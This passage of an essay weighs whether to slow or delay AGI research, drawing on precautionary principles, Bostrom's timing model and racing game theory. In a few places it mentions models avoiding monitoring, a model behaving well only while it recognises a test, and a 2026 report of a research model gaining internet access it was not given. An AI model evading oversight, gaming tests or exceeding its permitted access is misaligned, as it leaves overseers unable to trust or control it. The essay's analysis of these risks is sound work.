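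The philosopher Daniel Steel deals with such conflicts by requiring that no version of the principle recommend against the precautions it recommends. Regulators should first choose the harm they want to avoid, then require the least evidence that keeps the principle consistent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI would cause extinction and a 3% chance that delay would. If regulators act on any plausible threat of extinction, the principle forbids both proceeding and delaying. If they act only on risks above 3%, it forbids only proceeding. This gives them an answer, but they have to estimate the probabilities, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

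*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) defends special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible, for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much even an unlikely catastrophe matters. Politicians may put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And sometimes nobody knows how likely the catastrophe is.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) recommends that regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm pay to keep the option of preventing it later. Slowing AGI research could preserve that option, since a laboratory can usually end a delay but might not be able to recall an AGI. However, a slowdown could also delay medical treatments, and any resulting deaths would be irreversible too, so they count against it.

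In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls maximin "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to make people worse off. He finds it attractive under a few conditions, such as when nobody can assign probabilities. But even then he worries about giving up very large gains, and he notes that a technology may offer a small or unknown chance of a "miracle", the opposite of a worst case.

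AGI might cause human extinction, but it might also lead to a cure for ageing. Both probabilities are unknown, so anyone who opposes the research because of the first possibility has to explain why the second should count for less. The best answer is that people may still get the cure after a delay, whereas extinction would rule out any later benefit. That is a good reason to accept a delay, but a permanent ban would give up the cure as well.

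### The proactionary principle

In *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), the philosopher Max More argues that the freedom to innovate is so valuable that the burden of proof should fall on people who want to restrict it. He thinks that if earlier generations had widely applied the precautionary principle, there would be no chlorinated water, electricity supply or X-rays. The paper grew out of a 2004 meeting of the Extropy Institute, an organisation that promoted technological progress.

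Anyone who wanted to slow AGI research would have to show that the harm was severe and significantly probable. They would also have to estimate what people would lose, including indirect, widely spread losses, and allow for people's ability to adapt. Any restriction would have to be proportionate to the danger and have a set time for reconsideration.

These demands are reasonable, and many advocates of caution can meet at least some of them. A 10% chance of extinction is significant by any ordinary standard. Amodei's slowdown would meet the demands more easily than a ban with no end date, because it would let useful work continue while developers added safeguards. An objector who said only that nobody can rule out disaster would not meet them.

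Other parts of More's principle are poorly suited to AGI. He gives known threats priority over hypothetical ones, so cancer would come before extinction by AI no matter how likely experts thought extinction was. He also prefers compensation and repair to prohibition, and wants people to learn by acting. This works for a pesticide, because the maker can withdraw it and compensate the people it has harmed, but nobody could do that after an extinction.

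More and the Wingspread group both want an open process that considers every reasonable alternative, including doing nothing. When the evidence is inconclusive, research would wait under the Wingspread principle but go ahead under More's.

Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, compare the two principles and observe that how much people want to know before acting probably depends on what they stand to gain or lose. In one of their examples, companies profit from producing fuel but do not bear the full burden of the contamination. AI companies are in a similar position, since their investors would collect much of the profit from an early AGI while everyone shared the danger. These companies should not set the standard of proof for their own research.

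The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri suggests sharing the burden of proof. Objectors would have to give some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and developers would have to provide information about their work. This makes sense for AGI because developers know more about their models than anyone else. If the law treats a model as safe until somebody proves otherwise, its developer has a reason not to look for problems.

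The futurist David Wood, replying to an essay by More in *The rise of AI* (2023), warned against treating stopping and hurrying as the only choices. Wood wanted people to study where regulation had worked or failed in other industries, and which aspects of advanced AI had no precedent.

### Intelligence and extinction

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, a paper from August of that year, has an unusual reason for putting the burden on developers. Most people assume that general intelligence is valuable because it has done so much for humans. Klotz thinks evolution gives little support for such confidence:

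1. The groups of organisms that have lasted longest do not have general intelligence. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*.
2. Mass extinctions have not spared the cleverest animals. When an asteroid wiped out most of the dinosaurs, it helped to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to live in burrows or water.
3. General intelligence seems to be the only survival strategy that has endangered the species that uses it. Humans developed nuclear weapons within about 10,000 years of inventing agriculture.
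4. So nobody has shown that general intelligence helps a species survive in the long run, and it may do the opposite.
5. AGI would have the same weakness even if it were aligned, because it could change the world in ways it could not fully predict.
6. Therefore developers should have to show that the risks are manageable.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is not quite fair, because they are a whole group of species, most of them extinct, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species. Klotz also concedes that looking only at groups that survived is misleading, since many others without general intelligence died out.

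The evidence from mass extinctions is also weak, because no animal alive at the time was intelligent enough to foresee or deflect an asteroid. The most compelling objection, according to Klotz, is that intelligence could prevent extinction. He replies that humans so far seem to have created extinction risks faster than they have learned to control them.

That reply is more persuasive than the points about crabs, but it doesn't show that AGI would make matters worse. Humans already have general intelligence and nuclear weapons, and the fossil record can't settle whether adding AGI would increase the total danger or help people manage it. Klotz says only that the value of general intelligence is an open question, which is a good reason to ask developers for evidence.

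Klotz denies that his argument calls for a ban. He describes the precautionary principle as "a guide to the allocation of burden of proof, not an absolute prohibition". But the version he cites as the strongest is close to the Rio wording, which does not assign the burden of proof, so he needs the Wingspread version to reach his conclusion.

In its 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute similarly demanded that developers build powerful AI systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Systems that could have larger effects would require more confidence, so a company would need less evidence for a slightly better translation program than for AGI.

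A burden of proof that nobody could meet would amount to a ban, so Klotz's position differs from a ban only if developers could provide evidence that meets the burden.

### Evidence before AGI exists

Developers cannot fully test an AGI until they have built it, but under a strict burden of proof they could not build it until they had shown it was safe. Medicine has a milder version of this problem. Researchers usually test a new drug on animals and then on a small number of volunteers, so if it is harmful they can stop before most patients have taken it. Toxicologists usually set safe levels of exposure to a chemical by dividing a level that was acceptable in animal experiments by 100, because people may be more sensitive than the animals.

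Regulators could require AGI companies to meet the burden of proof at each step of their research. Before training a more capable model, a company would publish its tests of the current one and predict how the next would behave. It might predict, for example, how often the new model would try to avoid monitoring, and say what result would make the company stop. If several predictions in a row came true, outsiders would have some evidence that the company understood how its models changed as they became more capable. If a prediction failed badly, the company would have to find out why before continuing.

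The company could also leave a safety margin by stopping well before it expected a model could escape human control. The size of the margin would be hard to choose, because nobody has the equivalent of a toxicologist's experience with thousands of chemicals.

A company can gather some evidence about its safeguards without an AGI. Outside testers can use existing models to attack its monitoring and containment, or play the part of a hostile AI themselves. A successful attack shows that the safeguards are inadequate, but a failed one is weaker evidence that they would hold against a system much more capable than the testers.

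The number of tests is unlikely to be the main difficulty, because a company could run about 160 in an afternoon. If a model passed that many independent tests without a failure, the company could be 95% confident that it fails less than 1.9% of the time, the threshold in the first example. A model that failed 1.9% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all.

The tests have to resemble the real launch, which is difficult because a model that can recognise a test might behave well only while the test lasts. The results also might not be independent. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so one hidden flaw could go unnoticed in all 160 tests and then cause a catastrophe in real use. Good behaviour would be more convincing if researchers could also tell why the model behaved well.

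Even strong evidence from weaker systems would leave some doubt about the first system able to defeat every safeguard. If Goertzel was right that nobody could prove an AGI safe, a standard that required proof would rule out AGI permanently. A lower standard would mean accepting some risk. Scientists can estimate the size of that risk, but they have no special authority to decide how much of it everyone else should bear.

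Developers could gather much of this evidence during a slowdown. Randall thinks a precaution should both protect people and produce information about the threat, and that people need less evidence of danger to justify a precaution that is likely to be informative. By this standard, a slowdown that gives outsiders time to test each model is easier to justify than a pause in which nobody learns anything. A ban on training more capable models might protect people while it lasted, but researchers could study only existing systems, which might never provide enough evidence to justify lifting the ban.

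## What delay costs, and how long a delay is worth

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and the effects of old age. That is about 31 million deaths in six months, the length of the pause proposed in 2023. If AGI would eventually cure most diseases, delaying it by six months might lead to millions of deaths that it would otherwise have prevented. The total would be lower than 31 million because AGI could not prevent every death and new treatments take time to reach patients.

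In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed case against a long delay. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. An impersonal view, which also counts the welfare of people who may or may not come to exist, can justify waiting far longer.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, argue that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies, much as Decker does, that everyone will also die if nobody builds it. He thinks launching superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make.

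He imagines a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without it she can expect to live for several more months, with a small risk of dying each day. The operation might kill her immediately, but if it succeeds she will have many more years in better health. She could wait for a more skilful surgeon, though she might die first. Applied to AGI, the argument has four steps:

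1. Everyone alive today will die within decades unless something stops ageing and disease.
2. A safe AGI could stop them.
3. The earlier people launch AGI, the more likely it is to kill everyone. The later they launch it, the more of them will already be dead.
4. Therefore they should launch it once further delay would cost them more expected years of life than it would save.

The comparison fits a seriously ill patient better than a healthy twenty-year-old, who is more like someone having heart surgery sixty years before she needs it.

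### Launch now or never

Bostrom begins by comparing an immediate launch with never launching at all. Let *m*₀ be a person's chance of dying each year without AGI and *m*₁ the chance after a successful launch. If these rates stay constant, life expectancy is 1/*m*₀ without AGI and 1/*m*₁ with it. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life before and after, and *x* the risk that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

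(1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ > *q*₀/*m*₀, which means that *x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

He estimates that the average person has 40 years left without AGI, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that with AGI, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the quality of life stays the same, launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages 42 years, slightly more than 40.

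If AGI raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If all 60 years were also twice as good, it would be about 67%.

Bostrom told readers in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that calling a 97% risk acceptable could be highly misleading, because the calculation shows only that average life expectancy would rise. It treats 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as valuable as 40, but most people don't value their own lives that way. They would refuse to flip a coin that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, even though the average outcome is the same as not playing. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting until AGI is safer, which is what most people who want a slowdown are asking for.

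### When to stop waiting

To include that option, Bostrom supposes that safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year. If people launch AGI after *t* years, when the risk is *P*, their expected remaining years of life are

*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *P*)/*m*₁.

The first part is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that they live to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times the life expectancy that follows. Differentiating with respect to *t* shows that waiting raises *E* as long as

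yearly fall in *P* > *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁.

The left side is what people gain by waiting. On the right, *m*₀ is the share of people who die during a year's wait, but only a fraction 1 − *P* of them would have survived a launch. The last term, *m*₁, is the small benefit everyone else gets from a year of ordinary life before launch.

Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. In the first year it falls by about five percentage points, while waiting costs only about 1.2, so people should wait. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, and the cost rises because more of those who die would have survived the launch. The two are equal when

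*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *r* is the continuous rate that corresponds to a 10% yearly fall, −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. With *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400, waiting stops paying when the risk reaches 18.6%. It takes 9.4 years to get there from 50% and about eight months from 20%. People who start at 5% should launch immediately.

The best wait for other combinations is as follows.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
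|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but a reader who rebuilt the model pointed out that the formula gives 31.4.)

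A long delay makes sense only if the initial risk from AGI is high and safety research makes moderate progress. If the research makes almost no progress, people die during the delay while the risk barely falls. A short delay is enough if progress is very fast.

At the 10% risk that many experts give, waiting is worthwhile only if safety work removes more than about 20% of the remaining risk each year. If safety work halved the risk every year, people should wait about 19 months and launch when the risk has fallen to about 3.4%.

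Bostrom's model greatly overstates the harm of waiting because it uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. That rate gives the right average life expectancy, but it would mean about 200 million deaths a year in a population of eight billion. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8%. Most people alive today are decades away from the age at which they are likely to die, so far fewer would die during a delay of a few years than the model predicts.

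Using a death rate of 0.8% in the same rule lowers the risk below which waiting is no longer worthwhile from 18.6% to about 6%. People who started at a 10% risk would then wait about four years instead of launching immediately. The correction matters less for long delays, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

### Impatience, caution and the worst-off

Some people value benefits less the further away they are. If they discount each future year by 3%, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never falls from 97% to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are so distant that they hardly count. Discounting also favours longer waits. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from eight months to 2.6 years.

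Discounting can have the opposite effect if AGI would also make life much better, because impatient people don't want to wait for the improvement. Bostrom finds that if life after AGI were twice as good, people with the same 3% discount rate should launch at a 20% risk without waiting. But however good life after AGI might be, they should still wait if the risk is above about 34% and falling by 10% a year, since they can't enjoy that life unless they survive the launch.

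He also allows for people who are cautious with their lives, using estimates from health economics. Someone with his middle level of caution would need about a 60% chance of success before taking a gamble that would either double her remaining years or kill her. When he combines this caution with the discounting and the better quality of life, the best wait is about 1.1 years if the risk starts at 20% and 8.4 years if it starts at 50%. At launch, the chance of killing everyone would still be about 18% in the first case and 21% in the second.

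Many people think society should give extra weight to those who are worst off. Bostrom argues that doing so favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not live to benefit from a later one. Poor countries have younger populations, but he thinks their people still die sooner on average.

Young people have the opposite interest. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after AGI, so for now she loses almost nothing by waiting and should want to wait as long as the risk keeps falling. Bostrom rejects the view, which some people hold, that living much beyond seventy adds little to a life. That view would favour a later launch, because the old would have less to gain and the young more to lose. Against it, he cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one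 month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

That is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's. Bostrom admits that a grandmother might prefer a later launch for this reason. He replies that young people also care about their parents and grandparents, so the two concerns may roughly cancel out.

The argument from the worst-off also assumes that they would get the treatment. One reader objected that perhaps only billionaires would get it. A poor person would then be accepting a risk of death for somebody else's benefit. If 3,000 people gained 1,360 years each and nobody else gained anything, average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours.

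### A short pause once AGI exists

The rule so far assumes safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to improve fastest just after developers reach AGI, because researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help them. He therefore treats the time until AGI is ready separately from any pause before launching it.

In his main scenarios, safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI is ready, then 25% a year for one year. The rate then falls to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% after that. At these rates, the risk falls by 30% in under four months and by nearly half in 16 months. If AGI were ready today, the best pause would be 3.6 months if the initial risk were 5%, and about 16 months if it were 20%.

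This gives him a reason to hurry before the pause, and he sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one example, AGI is five years away, safety improves by only 5% a year until then, and the risk today is 20%. He calculates that if developers could reach AGI immediately, they should do so and launch it 16 months later rather than spend the five years on slower safety work.

The advice depends on rates he assumed rather than measured. His recommended pauses often last exactly 0.3 or 1.3 years because he assumes progress will slow at those points. If researchers can already learn much of what they need from current models, as Amodei believes, there is less reason to hurry towards AGI. And if current models are already a kind of AGI, as Daniela Amodei has suggested, it may be time for the pause.

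He also assumes that all the danger comes at launch, so an AGI can't harm anyone while researchers study it. But in 2026 one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access without being launched. If an AGI might escape during the pause, developers need good containment before they build it, and hurrying would leave them less time to develop that containment.

Bostrom's last version adds safety tests. The starting risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and nobody knows which it is. Researchers run a test each time safety work has removed another 20% of the risk, and the system's chance of failing equals the risk at that moment. A system with an 80% risk will usually fail, but such tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

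The best launch date depends on test results. It is earlier if the system keeps passing its tests and later if it keeps failing them. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Bostrom points out that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

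Medical progress without AGI would be a reason to wait longer. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI, since most people alive today could expect to live to see it. That wait would carry a smaller risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. He doesn't estimate how likely such progress is, which is a serious gap, because existing AI systems might help bring it about. But systems just short of AGI might also help people make biological weapons or start wars, which would make waiting more dangerous. He thinks that if death rates change suddenly around that time, they are more likely to rise than fall.

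### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways that a delay that would be worthwhile in theory might do harm in practice. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need one. If governments write poor rules, companies may spend their time on paperwork that does nothing to reduce the danger. An exemption for national security could move the research into the military, with less public oversight and more emphasis on weapons.

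A pause could also lead to a sudden leap in AI capabilities when it ends, if chips and algorithms keep improving while companies are barred from training new models. Society would then have had no chance to get used to the systems in between. Scher and colleagues would restrict some research on algorithms partly to avoid such a leap. But stricter controls require stronger enforcement, which Bostrom fears could move the world towards totalitarianism.

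He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. He compares people who keep postponing AGI to a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps waiting another minute because the water is cold. This could happen even if everyone were rational. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each generation may have good reason to wait a few more decades.

He is most attracted to a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new enforcement agency, and it ends when a competitor catches up. He puts the current lead at a few months, whoever holds it, so the pause would be short. If American and Chinese projects were level, he thinks they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest computing centres were idle.

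Several items on the list are weaker objections to a pause. Governments might ignore calls for one, or research might continue elsewhere. These possibilities make campaigning for a pause less likely to do any good, but they don't add to the harm a successful pause would do, and such a pause might still be worthwhile. A pause that never ended, however, would be very harmful, even to people who now want AGI delayed.

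### What the model leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, which Häggström thinks should come from a solid majority of the world's population. In the surgery example, the patient decides for herself. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that people can analyse what is at stake in a choice without settling who should make it. That is reasonable, but it means his result can't justify a launch by a company that has not asked for anyone's consent.

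Häggström also thinks the paper puts too much weight on how long and how well people live and too little on what they want. He expects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000. Some want their grandchildren to have children, or want humanity to continue. People can have these wishes now, so there is reason to count the wishes even on a view that counts only existing people.

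Häggström is less fair when he says the paper sometimes recommends launching immediately at a 95% risk. In the basic timing model, this happens only if safety work makes no progress. Even if it reduced the risk by just 0.1% a year, waiting about 17 years would be worthwhile.

Bostrom wrote that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He would give it some seats in a "moral parliament", in which someone unsure which moral theory is right lets each theory influence the decision. Häggström calls such disclaimers a way to deny responsibility for a reckless conclusion. He has a point about the presentation, because Bostrom presents surgery as the appropriate comparison without adding that it fits only if future people don't count. But the analysis is still useful because it shows what follows from a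 view that many people partly share.

The model also relies heavily on AGI extending life. Bostrom told readers that he had picked a life expectancy of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, but the exact number makes little difference to the timing. In the basic model with risk falling by 10% a year, an infinite life expectancy would raise the level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile from 18.6% to 19.2%. But if AGI raised life expectancy only to 60, that level would fall to about 6%.

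Whether AGI would extend life at all matters much more. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a successful launch would give people 1,400 years, and otherwise their lives would go on as before. If they discount the future at 3% a year, they should wait until the risk of launching falls to about 2.5%, which takes about 13 years if it starts at 10%. The case for an early launch therefore depends on confidence that AGI would defeat ageing, as well as on how much people value the distant future.

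Death is the worst outcome in the model. If a few people used AGI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, but nobody died of old age, its life-expectancy calculation would count this as a success. Including such outcomes would favour a longer delay if researchers or governments could use the time to prevent them.

### People who do not exist yet

The largest disagreement is over future generations. Suppose everyone became infertile, but the people already alive still had long and happy lives. If only the welfare of existing people counts, nothing has gone wrong. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic said that almost any politician would consider this outcome a catastrophe. Bostrom replied that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now and spend far more on the current population.

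Both could be right, since people can care about future generations but less than they care about themselves. Another reader tested how much difference a little concern would make. In the basic model, with a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, people who think only of themselves wait eight months and can expect to live another 1,120 years. If they are willing to give up 10% of that for future generations, they can wait about 11 years and still expect to live another 1,008. The longer wait lowers the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6%.

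Once a delay has reached the length that is best for the people choosing it, waiting a little longer makes them only slightly worse off. It also makes extinction less likely, which matters enormously to anyone who counts future generations.

Bostrom took the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and showed that even a very long delay to technology can be best in theory if it makes extinction less likely. Suppose humanity would survive for a billion equally good years if it avoided early extinction. Reducing the risk of early extinction by one percentage point would then add ten million years on average. A century's delay that achieved this would be well worth it, even though everyone now alive would miss the benefits of AGI.

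Häggström also distrusts this kind of arithmetic. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom argued that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking such reasoning literally. Followed strictly, it could justify letting millions of people die for a tiny reduction in risk. The person-affecting calculation could instead justify accepting a large risk of extinction to save people alive today.

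The impersonal view does not favour waiting forever, because something else might destroy humanity first. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this danger against the risk from AGI. In this model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would increase the chance of surviving the launch by a percentage no greater than the chance of extinction from other causes that year. This is close to the rule for living people, with human extinction in place of individual deaths.

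The table compares the results for an AGI whose risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year. The 0.1% background risk is only an example.

| What a year's wait costs | Rate per year | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of living people, at Bostrom's assumed rate | 2.5% | 18.6% | None |
| Deaths of living people, at roughly the actual rate | 0.8% | About 6% | About 4 years |
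| Possible extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 0.9% | About 22 years |

If the background risk were 0.3% a year, waiting would no longer be worthwhile once the risk from launching AGI fell to about 2.8%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also noted that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. Sharing safety techniques with such people might not make everyone safer, because they may respond by launching sooner.

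### Growth against risk

In his 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones considers how long a planner should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. By Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses value as people get richer. The planner would tolerate a much greater total risk if the AI also reduced deaths from other causes.

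A simple example, not taken from Jones, shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 5 units, and AI would make everyone ten times richer. If each doubling of income adds about 0.7 units, a year of life would then be worth 7.3 units, and people should accept a risk of death of up to about 32%. If extra income instead loses its value faster, so that becoming ten times richer adds only 0.9 units and no amount of wealth could add more than 1, they should refuse any risk above about 15%. Even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of at most 17%.

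If AI instead doubled everyone's remaining years and left incomes unchanged, people who valued each year equally would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% in both cases. An extra healthy decade may be worth as much as the one before, whereas a second car adds less to a life than the first. This is why the strongest arguments for hurrying are usually about cures rather than higher incomes, which alone are a weak reason to risk extinction in a rich country.

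Jones had argued in earlier work that as societies get richer, it can make sense for them to slow growth or direct innovation towards saving lives. Leopold Aschenbrenner used the same idea in 2020 to argue for faster growth. In his view, humanity is advanced enough to build technologies that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing this. Faster growth could shorten that dangerous period and improve the odds of long-term survival, even if it raised the risk for a while. This helps only if people spend enough of the new wealth on safety. If AI companies spent most of it on training more powerful models, the danger could grow faster than people learned to control it.

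## Whether a slowdown of research would hold and make AI safer

Most calculations about delay are based on the assumptions that safety improves during the wait and that nobody else launches AGI first. If American companies halve their pace for two years while Chinese companies keep going, the Chinese companies may take the lead and run into the same dangers. If the Americans spend those two years serving customers instead of studying safety, their later launch will be about as risky as an earlier one. And if their best researchers leave for a country without limits on the research, the slowdown will mainly move the work elsewhere. So even a sound objection to AGI research may not give a government a good reason to slow it.

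Whether a slowdown would hold and make AI safer matters less to someone who thinks building AGI is wrong in itself. A researcher with that view has a reason to resign even if a colleague takes over her work. But she would need a further reason to support a law that only moved the work abroad.

### The case for racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for racing before replying to it. It has four assumptions:

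1. People can build AGI soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its competitors don't will have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.
3. Every country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other country is racing to build AGI, or probably will.

On this view, a country should avoid anything that slows its own research and try to slow its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the incentives with numerical payoffs, of which only the ranking matters. If two countries both hold back, they get 3 each, and if both race, they get 2 each. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each country does better by racing, so both race and get 2 instead of the 3 they would get if both held back.

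They then lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Even a perfectly aligned AGI could help its owner seize power, or provoke a rival into attacking before the AGI was ready. AI that could locate nuclear submarines might tempt a country to strike first. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not be decisive. The other country could steal the model or attack the data centre, and very fast progress might leave nobody in control of the AGI.

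| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 3 | 1 |
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |

With these numbers, racing is no longer always better than holding back, but it is never worse. A country that is at all unsure what its rival will do should still race, unless holding back would influence the rival's choice.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it would, because a country that races convinces its rival that it has to race too. They also expect cooperation to bring other benefits, such as shared safety research. If those benefits raise the payoff for mutual restraint above 3, each country does best by doing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma, in which both countries would rather hold back together but neither wants to hold back alone.

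In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that a race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries. But companies can race even if their governments don't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

### Whether safety research needs frontier systems

Supporters of racing also argue that slowing down would gain little, because progress in alignment depends on more capable AI. Findings about weak systems may not hold for strong ones, and strong systems could do much of the safety research themselves. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher.

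This argument may be right about which models researchers need, but it doesn't show that companies should replace those models quickly. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation before the next one arrives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that researchers will then have made less progress on safety by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

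Much safety research also consists of testing whether a model is dangerous. These tests are of little use to a company that would lose too much by stopping when a model fails. Other precautions don't depend on frontier models. A legislature needs time to debate a law, and the United States and China would need time to negotiate a treaty, however good the models were.

The argument is more persuasive against a long ban than against a slowdown. Researchers limited to the same models for twenty years might stop learning much from them. Amodei's proposal avoids this problem, because companies would keep building better models but spend longer on each.

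Scher and colleagues are less hopeful that AI could help with alignment. They think early AGIs may not be able to solve it quickly, and that any system capable enough to do so might be too dangerous to build. People would also have to know that the AGI was trying to help, or be able to get useful work out of one that wasn't.

Companies might not use the extra time for safety. OpenAI promised its alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured, but reportedly never delivered it. The company disbanded the team in 2024. A slowdown is more likely to reduce risk if its terms require safety work and outsiders can check that companies are doing it.

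### Why fear may not stop a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows how a race could continue even after everyone in it believes that it could kill them.

Two players are each deciding whether to deploy an AGI first. Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, π the probability that it is safe, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each player, and *I* the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

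Deploy first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Let the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe harms a player equally in both cases, so it doesn't affect which choice is better. Deploying first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, no matter how large *D* is.

Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100, there is a 50% chance that it is safe, a catastrophe reduces each player's payoff by 1,000, and deploying reduces the deployer's payoff by 10. Going first is worth −460 and going second is worth −500, so each player hurries to deploy a system that it expects will leave it worse off. If a catastrophe reduces each payoff by 10,000 instead, going first is worth −4,960 and going second is worth −5,000, so going first is still better by 40.

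Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy AGI despite an expected loss. In this example, it covers any AGI worth between 20 and 1,020. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, the upper end rises to 10,020. A worse catastrophe therefore leaves players just as willing to deploy, and widens the range of values at which deploying is against their own interests.

Players who think they are more careful than their rivals have a further reason to hurry. Suppose a player believes its own AGI has a 55% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, going first lowers the expected loss by 50, and that benefit grows with the size of the catastrophe. The people who most fear AGI could then be the most eager to build it first. Tan also expects that a limited AI disaster would not stop the race unless it led to laws that changed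 the payoffs.

This reasoning depends on Tan's assumption that the race is already under way and that if one player waits, the rival will deploy an equally risky system. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, its payoff would be 0 instead of −500, which is better than the −460 for going first. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models the choice players face before a race begins. According to Tan, the paper finds that both sides can stably hold back if the harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first.

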